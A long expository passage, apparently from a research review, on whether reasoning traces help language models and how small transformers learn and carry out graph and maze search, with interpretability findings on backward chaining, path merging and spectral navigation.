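The clearest evidence against a broad reading is in the paper's appendix. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written out in English. Without traces it solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes, so traces could add almost nothing. On depth-first mazes it solved 78.2% without traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. On caves, both kinds of trace did worse than none. The researchers call these results largely consistent with the rest and note that Qwen3 may have seen mazes before.

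Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory ran the study, compared traces to "mumblings" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In his view, they work like muttering to jog one's memory. They bring the model closer to something it can retrieve, and the words themselves hardly matter. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called a related critique by Apple researchers wrong and blamed a quirk of now-obsolete models. He did not discuss the swapped traces.

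### Meaningless tokens as room to compute

One explanation for the swapped-trace result is that tokens help regardless of their content, because each one brings another forward pass. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested this in 2024 by training small transformers with rows of dots, known as filler tokens, in place of written reasoning. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the models learned to use the dots only if their training also included written reasoning that split the problem into parts a model could work on in parallel.

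Large language models have since become able to benefit from extra tokens before an answer without special training. Redwood Research found that adding a row of numbers before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without reasoning in words. Earlier work had found no such gain in models released before 2024.

Brauer and colleagues found that filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. They could read the intermediate values of the calculation from the model's activations at the dots. When they copied what the model had stored at the dots for one question into a run on a similar question, the answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in about 6% it became the answer to the first question. So the dots held part of the calculation, but the activations looked more like a normal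 forward pass spread over many positions than like step-by-step working.

That fits how a transformer works. Dots give the model more positions to compute in but no more steps in sequence, because they are the same whatever the model has computed, and a layer can use only what earlier layers produced. When the model writes out an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer, so the next forward pass can build on it from the start.

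Filler can also change a model's score for reasons other than hidden computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the benefit depended on the type of filler and on how many worked examples the prompt contained. On multi-step arithmetic, the model stayed near 0% with every filler. Some word fillers, such as animal names, cut its multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, apparently because the model stopped using the answer format.

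A swapped trace is a better training exercise than a row of dots, because to write one the model must still learn which cells are neighbours and how to count blocks to a goal. Valmeekam and colleagues did not train a maze model on dots, so their results can't separate the benefit of that practice from the benefit of extra tokens.

### When an irrelevant trace stops helping

If irrelevant traces only give a model room to compute, they should fail on problems that need many steps in strict order. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Two of the researchers also worked on the maze study. Each problem is a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose edges show which quantities depend on which, so a program can check whether every line of a solution uses the right inputs. The models had 124 million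 parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 operations.

On a mixture of problems like those in training, most of them short, models trained with correct traces solved 100%, models trained with swapped traces 81.7% and models trained with no traces 87.6%. On problems with exactly 15 operations, correct traces gave 98.8%, swapped traces 19.9% and no traces 24.7%. With 20 operations, correct traces still gave 83.3%, while the other two models scored little better than the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. Swapped traces never beat having no trace. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes differ because a new kind of maze changes the layout within the same grid, whereas a longer word problem requires more steps in sequence.

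Even so, a useful trace doesn't have to be readable. Another experiment scrambled the words in roughly the first 30% of each training trace. On 15-operation problems the resulting model solved 74.9%, three times the score without traces, although none of its traces passed the checker. The scrambled part still contained the names and values that the later steps needed. This agrees with the proposal in *State over Tokens* (2025) to treat reasoning tokens as a store that carries information from one forward pass to the next, rather than as an explanation in English.

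A correct answer after a faulty trace doesn't always point to hidden computation either, because a model can follow its faulty steps and still reach the right answer by luck. The models trained on correct traces behaved like the maze models as problems got harder, and the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. About half of those traces looked fine on their own and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. In most of this group, the model had used the wrong quantity, which happened to have the same value as the right one, or later multiplied the mistake by zero. Such coincidences are common in these problems because all the arithmetic is modulo 23, which allows only 23 values.

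Equally correct traces can also differ in how useful they are for training. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained to find shortest paths using either efficient traces or depth-first traces that were about 75% longer. Both kinds of trace gave every cost correctly and led to an optimal path. Only the model trained on the longer traces generalised well to new graphs, which suggests that a trace's usefulness depends partly on how easily a model can learn to produce each next step.

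### Verdicts that ignore the evidence

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) gives the clearest example of how a model can write a plausible search that goes wrong. Patel's puzzles came from a public competition and include cryptarithms, which give a few equations with symbols in place of digits. The solver must work out which digit each symbol stands for and what the operator symbols mean, so that every equation is true. A program that searched with backtracking solved about 71% of the cryptarithms. Patel wrote out the program's searches in eleven styles and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter language model, Nemotron-3-Nano, on each, but accuracy stayed between 1% and 7%.

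An audit of 7,566 lines of the model's output traced the fault to its verdicts, such as whether to keep or drop a candidate. The arithmetic was right on 97–100% of lines, depending on the type of line, but the verdict followed from that arithmetic only 16–57% of the time. In one case the model needed a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then concluded that nothing matched and dropped the correct operation. During training, "none matches, drop" had always appeared where it was true, so the model could score well by learning when the phrase usually came up, without learning to check. When it worked from its own text, it also wrote the phrase where it was false.

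Patel then put the code for the symbols into the prompt, which removed most of the searching, and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57% (24 of 42 puzzles). With half of the code, it was only 4.8% (2 of 42). These results show that the search was the obstacle and that the model could do most of the remaining work.

These results don't support the title's suggestion that no written search is learnable. Giving the model the code removes the search rather than making it easier to write down. Models have learned to write useful searches for Countdown and for mazes, and Patel's own results include a partial success. On puzzles about rules for rewriting strings of bits, hand-written traces gave about 5% accuracy because they stated the rule without showing how to find it. Training on the model's own successful attempts raised accuracy from 53% to 68%. The competition's winners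 avoided the problem by having their model memorise a catalogue of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, each with its possible solutions. The model then only had to recall the candidates and do a short search to check them against the other equations. The study is also small, with one training run for each setting, though three other language models that Patel fine-tuned on the same traces did no better.

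### Decisions that depend on the past

Patel's model failed to use the right evidence in its context, while the 3-SAT models of Phua and colleagues used evidence that should not have counted. Suppose one condition requires that x and y are not both true, and another requires x to be false, y to be true, or z to be false. Setting x to true forces y to be false, so if z is also true, the second condition fails. The search must then back up, regardless of the steps that led to that position. But an ordinary transformer's choice often depended on those steps, as the previous section described.

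Training permits this because it only rewards predicting the next token of a solver's trace. The search history helps predict the solver's next step, so a model can predict well by using the history without learning the rule. Phua and colleagues showed that the same kind of transformer can learn the rule from different data. When they trained one on 100,000 separate positions with no history, it solved 93.0% of puzzles, about the same as the models with blocked attention, which were trained on full traces.

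Blocking attention between steps guarantees consistent decisions only if token numbering also restarts at each step. Otherwise the tokens' positions would reveal how long the search had been running. Softer remedies did not work. Hiding random earlier steps during training, showing only the last three steps, and blanking out the history each produced models that solved about 3–4% of puzzles when they had to work from the current state alone. Adding a penalty for inconsistent decisions made the model consistent but useless, because it never backed up.

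Dependence on history also made the models worse at choosing which branch to try. When given a perfect detector of dead ends, models with blocked attention solved every puzzle, while ordinary models averaged 46.3% and varied widely between training runs.

Blocked attention solves a fairly narrow problem, though. Without the outside program that tracked the consequences of each choice, every model solved almost no puzzles. The researchers also tried and failed to teach the models to recognise an unsolvable position before any contradiction appeared. When the trace left out the state of each variable, the models with blocked attention solved under 5% of puzzles, because they could no longer look back to find it.

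## What training data makes a transformer search within a single forward pass?

A transformer can learn to search internally, but usually only if its training data include both problems that no shortcut solves and easier versions of those problems. The best-known failure is on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graph, where models with ordinary training chose the correct arm no more often than chance.

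### The star-graph puzzle

For each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 star graphs and trained models to write the path from the centre to the goal. Within an experiment, all training and test graphs had the same number of arms and the same arm length, and differed only in their node numbers and the order of their edges. They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network without attention. The models could learn their training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs with d arms they found the path only about one time in d.

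To see why, take an invented graph with five arms of four edges each:

- 40 → 7 → 61 → 18 → 93
- 40 → 25 → 3 → 77 → 52
- 40 → 88 → 14 → 36 → 9
- 40 → 31 → 70 → 5 → 64
- 40 → 12 → 46 → 99 → 20

The prompt lists the 20 edges in random order, followed by the start, 40, and the goal, 9. During training, the model predicts each node of the answer from the correct earlier ones:

| Node to predict | Answer so far | What it takes |
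|---|---|---|
| 88 | 40 | Five edges leave 40, so the model must trace back from the goal: 9, 36, 14, 88 |
| 14 | 40, 88 | Copy the end of the only edge that starts at 88 |
| 36 | 40, 88, 14 | Copy the end of the only edge that starts at 14 |
| 9 | 40, 88, 14, 36 | Copy the end of the only edge that starts at 36 |

Only the first of these predictions needs search. A model that learns to copy gets the other three right and has a one-in-five chance of guessing the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. To check that their models used it, they supplied a randomly chosen first node. On almost every kind of graph, the models followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

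The proposed reason the model never learns the first node is that copying the later ones removes the feedback that would have taught it to search. Tracing back from 9 to 88 takes several successive look-ups, and if any one of them is wrong, the final answer is no better than a guess. Suppose a model could do each look-up in ten ways, only one of them right. Four look-ups would then give 10,000 combinations, and training on the first node alone would not show that a combination with three right steps was closer than one with none. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) makes the related argument that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right arm is at least as hard as learning parity, which means judging whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Parity is very hard for transformers to learn because changing any single bit changes the answer.

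Two changes to training support this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, which requires no search. Even small models trained from scratch learned this task. They also tried keeping the normal order but replacing the earlier nodes of the answer with a blank symbol, so the models had nothing to copy from. Most models could then no longer fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and solved new graphs too. One of these models learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it had discovered backward chaining.

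### Is copying really to blame?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) tested whether copying is harmful in itself by removing it, training transformers to predict only the first node after the centre. The models still failed in all 11 runs at each size from two to five arms. So copying hurts only because a model learns as little from later nodes it copies as from later nodes it never sees. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the same test for the final version of their paper, and Frydenlund reports that this explanation was what they had meant.

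Frydenlund also proved that suitable weights exist, even for a transformer whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. The question is therefore why training doesn't find them. Overfitting was part of the reason. With 100 node numbers to choose from, there are so many possible graphs that a model almost never sees the same graph with two different goals, so it can fit its training set through coincidences between node numbers. Adding copies of each graph with other goals reduced overfitting. With these copies and more layers, a transformer whose tokens could all attend to one another learned the task in at least 91% of runs at every size from two to five arms, but one whose tokens could attend only to earlier ones still failed.

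Changing how the graph is written can introduce a new shortcut, as an apparent success in the same study shows. Frydenlund listed each arm's edges together and in order, shuffled only the arms, and put the start and goal before the graph. The ordinary transformer then learned the task in every run. But in this layout the correct first node always comes a fixed number of tokens before the goal in the edge list, so the model can find it by counting back from there without following any edges.

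### Six changes that made the task learnable

In a second study, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) attributed transformers' failure to learn graph search to too much supervision. During training, the model is given the correct earlier nodes of the path, which turns most of the task into copying. Frydenlund trained ordinary eight-layer transformers on 100 million graphs, generating new ones throughout to prevent overfitting, and counted a run as a success if the model wrote more than 95% of paths correctly. No run succeeded. The study then tested changes to the data or the training signal one at a time.

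**Listing edges in order.** In a shuffled list, the edge 14 → 36 might come before or after 88 → 14. Information can flow only forwards through the text, so the model has to learn a different rule for each case. If each arm's edges are listed in the order they appear along the arm, the model needs only one rule, even though the edges of different arms are still mixed together.

During training, some nodes in the answer so far are blanked out or replaced with random ones. Suppose the answer ends 88, 14, 36, 9, where 9 is the goal. The model can predict 36 without seeing 14 by finding the edge that ends in 9, which is one step back from the goal. Predicting 14 without seeing 88 takes two steps back, and predicting 88 takes three. Hiding nodes therefore turns one hard problem into a series of easier ones, each containing the one before it.

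**Predicting all the remaining nodes.** At every position, an extra training signal teaches the model to rank the remaining nodes of the correct arm in order, above all other nodes. So at the first position, it has to work out 36 and 14 as well as 88.

Most training graphs are trees with side branches along the arm that leads to the goal, so the model faces several smaller versions of the same choice. One in ten is a plain star.

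The goal can be moved to any node on the arm. If the goal is 88, the model needs no tracing, and if the goal is 14, the model needs one step.

**Varying the arm length.** Short arms provide the easy cases.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over the numbers of arms tested, usually with five runs for each. The hiding row gives the results for blanking out nodes at random.

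| Change | Can the model still copy? | 2–5 arms of 4 edges | 2–3 arms of 8 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 | not tested |
| Edges in order | Yes | 90 | 20 |
| Parts of the answer hidden | Less often | 85 | 20 |
| All remaining nodes predicted | Yes | 95 | 100 |
| Trees | Less often | 100 | 40 |
| Goal moved | Yes | 80 | not tested |
| Arm length varied | Yes | 100 | 30 |

The last row slightly overstates its method's success, because those models were also tested on shorter arms. The table still shows that a model can learn to search while copying remains available. Frydenlund argues that these changes all break the task into smaller versions of itself, although putting the edges in order seems to help mainly by simplifying what the model has to learn. Varying the number of arms while keeping their length fixed does not give the model an easier version of the tracing, and no run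 that used this change alone succeeded.

Another experiment suggests that tracing an arm is harder than choosing one. Before answering, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm, sorted by node number. It learned to name the first node of the first arm in the list, but then usually couldn't name that arm's last node, even though only one path leads there. Only 4 of 80 runs with this setup learned the task.

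The successes are fragile, and most of them fade as arms get longer. *The Belief State Transformer* also reports trying a moved goal, without success. Frydenlund found a likely reason. In the revised set-up, 16 of 20 runs succeeded. Only 3 of 20 did with a fixed training set, 100 possible node numbers, and the start and goal placed after the graph, as in the original experiments, so a researcher who tried the idea once could easily have concluded that it doesn't work.

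Other researchers kept the star graphs and changed what the model has to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the model to predict its own next internal state, and reports success on every star graph tested. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps ordinary next-token training but puts a later node of the path before the answer as a hint. The hint is never the first node, because that would bring the shortcut back. On a star with two arms of length ten, the model could solve the task by generating its own hints.

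### Teaching search on varied graphs

Saparov and colleagues used a much wider range of graphs, and their models had to name only the next node on the way to the goal. If there were several paths, the next node on any of them counted as correct. Since the model wrote only one node, it had no earlier part of the answer to copy from.

Their transformer was tiny, with six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden width of 16. Every token could attend to every other, including later ones, which avoids the trouble Frydenlund's models had with the order of the edges. The prompt had room for 128 tokens, enough for a graph of up to 41 nodes. Each model trained on 883 million examples. A program generated these during training and discarded any that matched a test example, so the model could not succeed by memorising. The researchers then varied how the program generated the graphs.

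**Naïve graphs** are generated at random. The program puts the nodes in a line, gives each one between one and four incoming edges (most often one) from nodes to its left, and then shuffles the names. This can produce any graph without cycles in which no node has more than four incoming edges, but the lookahead is typically 1 or 2 because the start and goal are usually close together or the wrong branches soon end. Lookaheads above 6 almost never occur.

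**Star graphs** follow Bachmann and Nagarajan's design, except that the number of arms and their length vary between graphs.

**Balanced graphs** are designed to make every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally common. To build one, the program:

1. draws a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, where L is the lookahead it wants;
2. adds one or more rival chains from the start, each with L or L + 1 edges, so the model cannot rule them out early;
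3. adds a chain that leads into the start;
4. adds further nodes with up to three edges in and three out, and links them more often to nodes that already have many links;
5. shuffles the names.

Without steps 3 and 4, the start would always be the only node with no incoming edge, and every other node would have exactly one. A model could then exploit those regularities instead of learning a general search method. With both steps, counting edges no longer gives the same clues, and the rival chains are too long for a shallow search to eliminate.

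### What each kind of training graph taught

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new graphs. L is the lookahead of the balanced test graphs. The model in the last row trained only on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12.

| Training graphs | Naïve test | Star test | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
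| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The naïve model is very accurate on naïve graphs, but its accuracy drops sharply between lookaheads 4 and 5. Accuracy rises to about 50% on the longest lookaheads only because a 41-node graph with a lookahead of 20 has room for just two long branches, so a guess is right half of the time. The training data included lookaheads of 5, but so rarely that errors on them added almost nothing to the loss.

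The star model does much better on balanced graphs than on naïve ones. This is probably because a balanced graph is a star with a few extra nodes, whereas the paths in a naïve graph often split and rejoin. Only the balanced model does well on every type of graph, and it scored 99% on naïve graphs without training on them.

The model in the last row answered 99% correctly at lookahead 13 and 96% at 14, but only 84% at 15, and it was at chance by 17. The balanced model, also with six layers, handled lookaheads up to 20, so the training data set this limit. Saparov and colleagues attribute it to how the model joins short paths into longer ones, an algorithm the next section describes.

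Frydenlund points out that these figures come from the best training run, not an average over many. They show that a transformer this small can learn to search almost perfectly, but not that it usually will. Its success depends heavily on the size of the graph, as a later section explains.

To test whether the results depended on using bare lists of edges, Saparov and colleagues rewrote the problems as English logic puzzles like the one about Alice, replacing edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Each word and punctuation mark was a token. Training went much as it had with bare edges, and again became harder as the graphs grew. The models were trained from scratch on the English version, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn the same search from sentences, but not that a model trained on edge lists can apply its skill to text.

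### Why similar graphs gave opposite results

The star model of Saparov and colleagues learned a task much like the one that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn. Frydenlund attributes the difference mainly to the varied graphs and arm lengths, which supply easy cases along with hard ones. That explanation fits the experiments with varied arm lengths, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues let their model attend in both directions, trained it on thousands of times as many examples, and used a different training algorithm. No experiment has separated all of these effects.

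In each failure, a model could do well in training, or at least as well as it ever learned to, without searching far. It copied the next node on ordinary star graphs and searched only a few steps on naïve graphs. But removing the shortcut is not always enough. Frydenlund's models that predicted only the first node had nothing to copy and still failed, while those trained on arms of different lengths could copy and often succeeded. The training data have to contain problems that the shortcut gets wrong, and some of these have to be easy enough for a model to learn from.

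Researchers disagree about how far this applies outside graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but did not test, that a model trained on novels could fail in the same way. A writer may choose a backstory because it will resolve the plot, but a model that reads the backstory first can learn to predict the resolution from it without learning to plan one. Frydenlund doubts the conjecture because the star-graph failure disappears after small changes to the task and depends on shuffled edges and nodes without meaning. Ordinary text rarely has either feature. But Frydenlund expects the problem to matter more as developers train language models on symbolic reasoning tasks, where each token often follows directly from the one before.

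## Which search algorithms have been found inside trained transformers?

Researchers have analyzed the internals of small transformers and found three search methods: tracing back from the goal one edge per layer, merging sets of reachable nodes, and moving to whichever node looks closest to the goal. The evidence for the third is weaker than for the other two. A fourth study, of movement on grids, found how a model tracks its position but not how it plans a route. None of these models carries out A\*.

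### Reading activations and changing them

Every correct search algorithm gives the same answers, so researchers can't identify the one a transformer uses from its accuracy. Instead, they read or change its activations.

The usual tool for reading a model's activations is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recover some fact from them, such as which edge a token's vector describes. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it.

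The usual way to change activations is activation patching, which copies them from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the model's activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and swaps in the saved activations at one place, such as one layer's output at one token. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test doesn't show where the model represents what they share, such as the language and grammar. In a graph experiment, the two prompts might list the same edges and differ only in the goal.

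The direction of copying determines what a patch tests. A patch that spoils a good run tests whether a part is necessary, and a patch that repairs a bad run tests whether it is sufficient. If a model needs two look-ups to find a path, spoiling either one ruins the answer, but if both are already spoiled, repairing one doesn't restore it. If either look-up is enough alone, spoiling one does nothing, and repairing one restores the answer. Each layer's attention consists of one or more heads, which can draw on different tokens. Some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher disables another head, so a single patch can make an important head look less important than it is.

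### Climbing back from the goal

The most thorough account of one model comes from Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a transformer with six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees, each with 16 nodes and at most two children per node. Given the edges, a goal with no children, and the root, the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

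One of their example trees has two long branches, and the goal is 13:

- 14 → 11 → 1 → 3 → 0 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 15 → 13
- 14 → 10 → 5 → 12 → 9 → 8 → 6

Suppose the model has already written the path as far as 0. It now finds the next node by backward chaining:

| Layer | What the head does at the final token | Node it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal from the prompt | 13 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 13 | 15 |
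| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 15 | 7 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in 7 | 2 |
| 5 | Finds the edge that ends in 2 | 4 |

Node 4 comes directly after 0, so the model outputs 4. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that make these moves deduction heads. These heads rely on the first layer, which copies each edge's first node into the vector of its second node. For the edge 7→15, a later head that attends to the token "→15" therefore also retrieves 7.

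The first layer is used for copying, so a six-layer model can climb at most five edges this way. The goal is nine edges from the root, so the model runs other climbs at the same time. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it uses tokens with no other role, such as the commas between edges, as working memory, and they call these register tokens. Each one starts at a node selected in the first layer and climbs from there. In the last layers, the final token joins these partial paths to its own.

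Suppose one comma starts from node 2 and another from node 3. After four layers, the final token has traced the path up from 13 to 2, the first comma from 2 to 3, and the second from 3 to 14. Together, these paths connect the goal, 13, to the root, 14, and the last path gives the answer, 11.

The starting nodes of these side climbs can't depend on the goal, because the edges come before it in the prompt and each token can attend only to earlier ones. The climb at a given comma position usually starts from the same node number in every tree, and starts from another only if that node has no children or has not yet appeared in the prompt. So it is partly luck whether the stretches join up for a particular tree.

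When they don't, the model falls back on a one-step check for dead ends. In the last two layers, each edge raises the score of the node it starts from and lowers the score of the node it points to, except that edges leaving the current node don't count. In the middle of a branch, the two effects cancel. At the root of the example tree, nodes 11 and 10 each gain from the edge below them and lose nothing from the edge above, so they tie for the highest score. If 10 had been a dead end, it would have gained nothing, and the check would have favoured 11. The check tends to help on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches.

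### How strong the evidence for climbing is

The researchers tested the main climb with causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching that involves swapping activations that should mean the same thing if the account is right. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees where that node is the same. They made such swaps for every layer, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but swaps in the last two layers made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, because those layers do something else when the goal is far away.

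For the side climbs, a probe recovered the expected partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect). Replacing the activations of those tokens after layer 4 with activations from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost none on paths of five, and a large effect on longer paths, as the account predicts.

The evidence for the dead-end check is weaker. Probes found the current node's children in the last layer (F1 of 0.98), and the researchers worked out the scoring rule from the weights of the two heads. They also repeated the swapping experiment without changing what the last two layers took from the edges and registers, and the model kept most of its performance at every path length. But this would also have protected anything else those layers were doing.

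The findings cover a fairly easy case. Each node in a tree has at most one parent, so there is only one path up from any node. The prompts also used different tokens for a node depending on whether it began or ended an edge, which makes the look-ups easier. Although the model was trained on shuffled edges, the analysis covers only prompts that listed the edges from the bottom of the tree to the top. Xu and colleagues later looked for the same backward route in star graphs, but they relied on attention patterns rather than interventions.

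The same first-layer preparation also appears in two quite different models. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examines two six-layer transformers that solve small loop-free mazes with 94–97% accuracy. In both, heads in the first layer gather each connection between two cells into the vector of the semicolon that follows it. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into separate features without being given those features in advance, the researchers found features that stood for single connections. Switching one on or off could make the model choose a path as if that connection had been added to the maze or removed from it, though switching features on worked better than switching them off.

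This shows that the model uses an internal map, but not how it finds a path through it. Earlier researchers had found the connections in such models with linear probes, but failed to steer the models by changing what the probes read. Spies and colleagues suggest that this failed because a single probe direction mixes separate features. One of their two models stored each connection as two features, a general one for semicolons and one for the particular connection.

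### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Climbing from one place advances the search by one edge per layer. The models that Saparov and colleagues trained on balanced graphs appear to advance many more edges per layer by using an algorithm called path merging. The vector for each node holds the set of nodes known to be reachable from it. In each layer, a node attends to another node at the boundary of its set and adds that node's set to its own.

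Take a chain of nine nodes, 1 → 2 → … → 9. All nine work at once, but the table follows three of them:

| After layer | Reachable from 1 | Reachable from 3 | Reachable from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 6–9 |
| 4 | 2–9 | 4–9 | 6–9 |

In layer 3, node 1 has node 3 in its set, so it adds node 3's set to its own and gains nodes 4 and 5. In layer 4 it does the same with node 5, and its set then includes every node up to 9. The reach doubles with each layer, from one edge to two, four and eight. Six layers could reach 32 edges, more than the 20 needed for the longest lookahead in these experiments. The model can equally well store, for each node, the set of nodes that can reach it.

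To choose a branch, the model must also compare the start's neighbours. In the town from the first section, G is in the set for C but not in the set for A, so the right move from S is to C.

To find out whether trained models do this, Saparov and colleagues built a method that reconstructs the computation for one prompt at a time. It has five steps:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations, its attention weights (the amounts that each token takes from every other) and its output.
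2. In the last layer, change each weight that feeds the final token, first to zero and then to a large value. Mark the weight as important if the score of the model's answer drops by more than a set threshold. The second change is there because a token sometimes attends strongly to every other token except one, and that exception is what carries the information.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and mark the weights that affect either the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
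4. Work out what each important weight depends on. The researchers replace one node number in the prompt with an unused one, or erase one token's position, and check whether the match between the two tokens weakens. This uses patching, with the earlier layers' attention held fixed so that only the layer under study can react.
5. Build up the computation from the first layer. A transfer of information counts as explained only if earlier explained transfers could have supplied what it depends on. Finally, discard any transfers that do not lead to the answer.

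The method does not assume a particular algorithm, but the test that follows is specific to path merging. A program sorted the transfers into merges and simple copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. It counted a prompt as explained by path merging if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried that node's information to the final token.

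The researchers tested 2,000 new prompts, 100 in each of 20 groups, mostly sorted by lookahead. In the model trained on balanced graphs, path merging explained 92–99% of the prompts in each group. In an untrained model with random weights, it explained 0–5%, so the method does not detect path merging in every model.

A model can pass the test without getting the answer right, though. The model trained on lookaheads of at most 12 could only guess at much longer ones, yet path merging explained at least 76% of its prompts in every group. Saparov and colleagues measured whether information about the path reached the final token, and a model can gather that information and still pick the wrong branch. They also say the models may use other algorithms or shortcuts alongside path merging on some prompts, and the sorting step would have discarded much of the evidence for these.

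The merges are less efficient than the ideal version in the table. A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. If node 1 already holds {1, 2} and node 2 holds {2, 3}, a maximal merge uses both, whereas a wasteful one might use an older copy of node 2 that holds only {2}. In the balanced model, 69–86% of merges were maximal. Its six layers were more than it needed, so training didn't push it to merge more efficiently. Saparov and colleagues think the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed soon after 14 because it learned merges that reached far enough for its training graphs but didn't double the reach every time.

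The method requires many runs of the model, and the number of runs grows with the number of attention weights, prompts and changes to test. A six-layer model has about 98,000 attention weights for a 128-token prompt. The researchers could apply the method only to their small models.

### Moving towards the closest edge

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths and found no sign of any round-by-round algorithm. The graphs had 3 to 10 nodes and two-way edges, and could contain loops. The two-layer model was correct on 99.42% of a test set of new graphs. One-layer models failed to learn the task.

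In the second layer, the researchers found heads that attend to the edges touching the current node and heads that attend to the edges touching the goal. In the four-head model, for example, one head gave edges at the goal about 24 times as much attention as it gave other edges. To find out what these heads compare, the researchers looked at the vector for each edge after the first layer. Edges that are close in the graph seemed to have vectors that are close together.

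The map resembles one from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvectors of matrices. First, turn the graph into its line graph, in which every edge becomes a node and two nodes are linked if the original edges share an end. Then compute the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, D lists how many links each node has, and I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of L gives every edge of the original graph a number. For the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, the numbers change gradually from one edge to the next.

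Take a straight two-way street with five corners, 1 to 5. Its four edges get these numbers:

| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.58 |

To get from corner 2 to corner 5, the rule compares the number for each edge at 2 with −0.58, the number for the only edge at 5. Edge 1–2 is about 1.2 away and edge 2–3 is about 1.0 away, so it moves to 3. From there, edge 3–4 is only about 0.2 away, while edge 2–3 is still 1.0 away, so it moves to 4 and then to 5. Cohen and colleagues named this rule Spectral Line Navigation. It is greedy, meaning it takes the edge that looks best at each step and never reconsiders, and it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest path.

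The rule got 99.32% of the test set right when run as an ordinary program, almost the same as the transformer. This is only limited evidence that the transformer uses the rule, because any two methods that are over 99% accurate will agree on nearly every problem. The program also had flexibility that the model lacked. One number per edge was enough for about 80% of graphs, and for the others the researchers increased the count, apparently until the rule worked.

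The rest of the evidence is mostly correlational. Distances between edges in the model's activations correlated at 0.92 with distances on the spectral map, but any map that puts neighbouring edges close together would correlate with the spectral one to some extent. The natural test would have been to change the edge vectors and see whether the model took a different turn, but the researchers did not do this.

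The researchers did test a prediction about vector size. A graph with 10 nodes has up to 45 edges, so a full spectral map needs vectors of at least 45 numbers. Models with vectors of 64 or more numbers learned the task, and a model with 32 failed. The model with 32 succeeded when graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but failed when the limit was 35. These results fit the spectral account, although a different algorithm that stores every edge separately could have the same limit.

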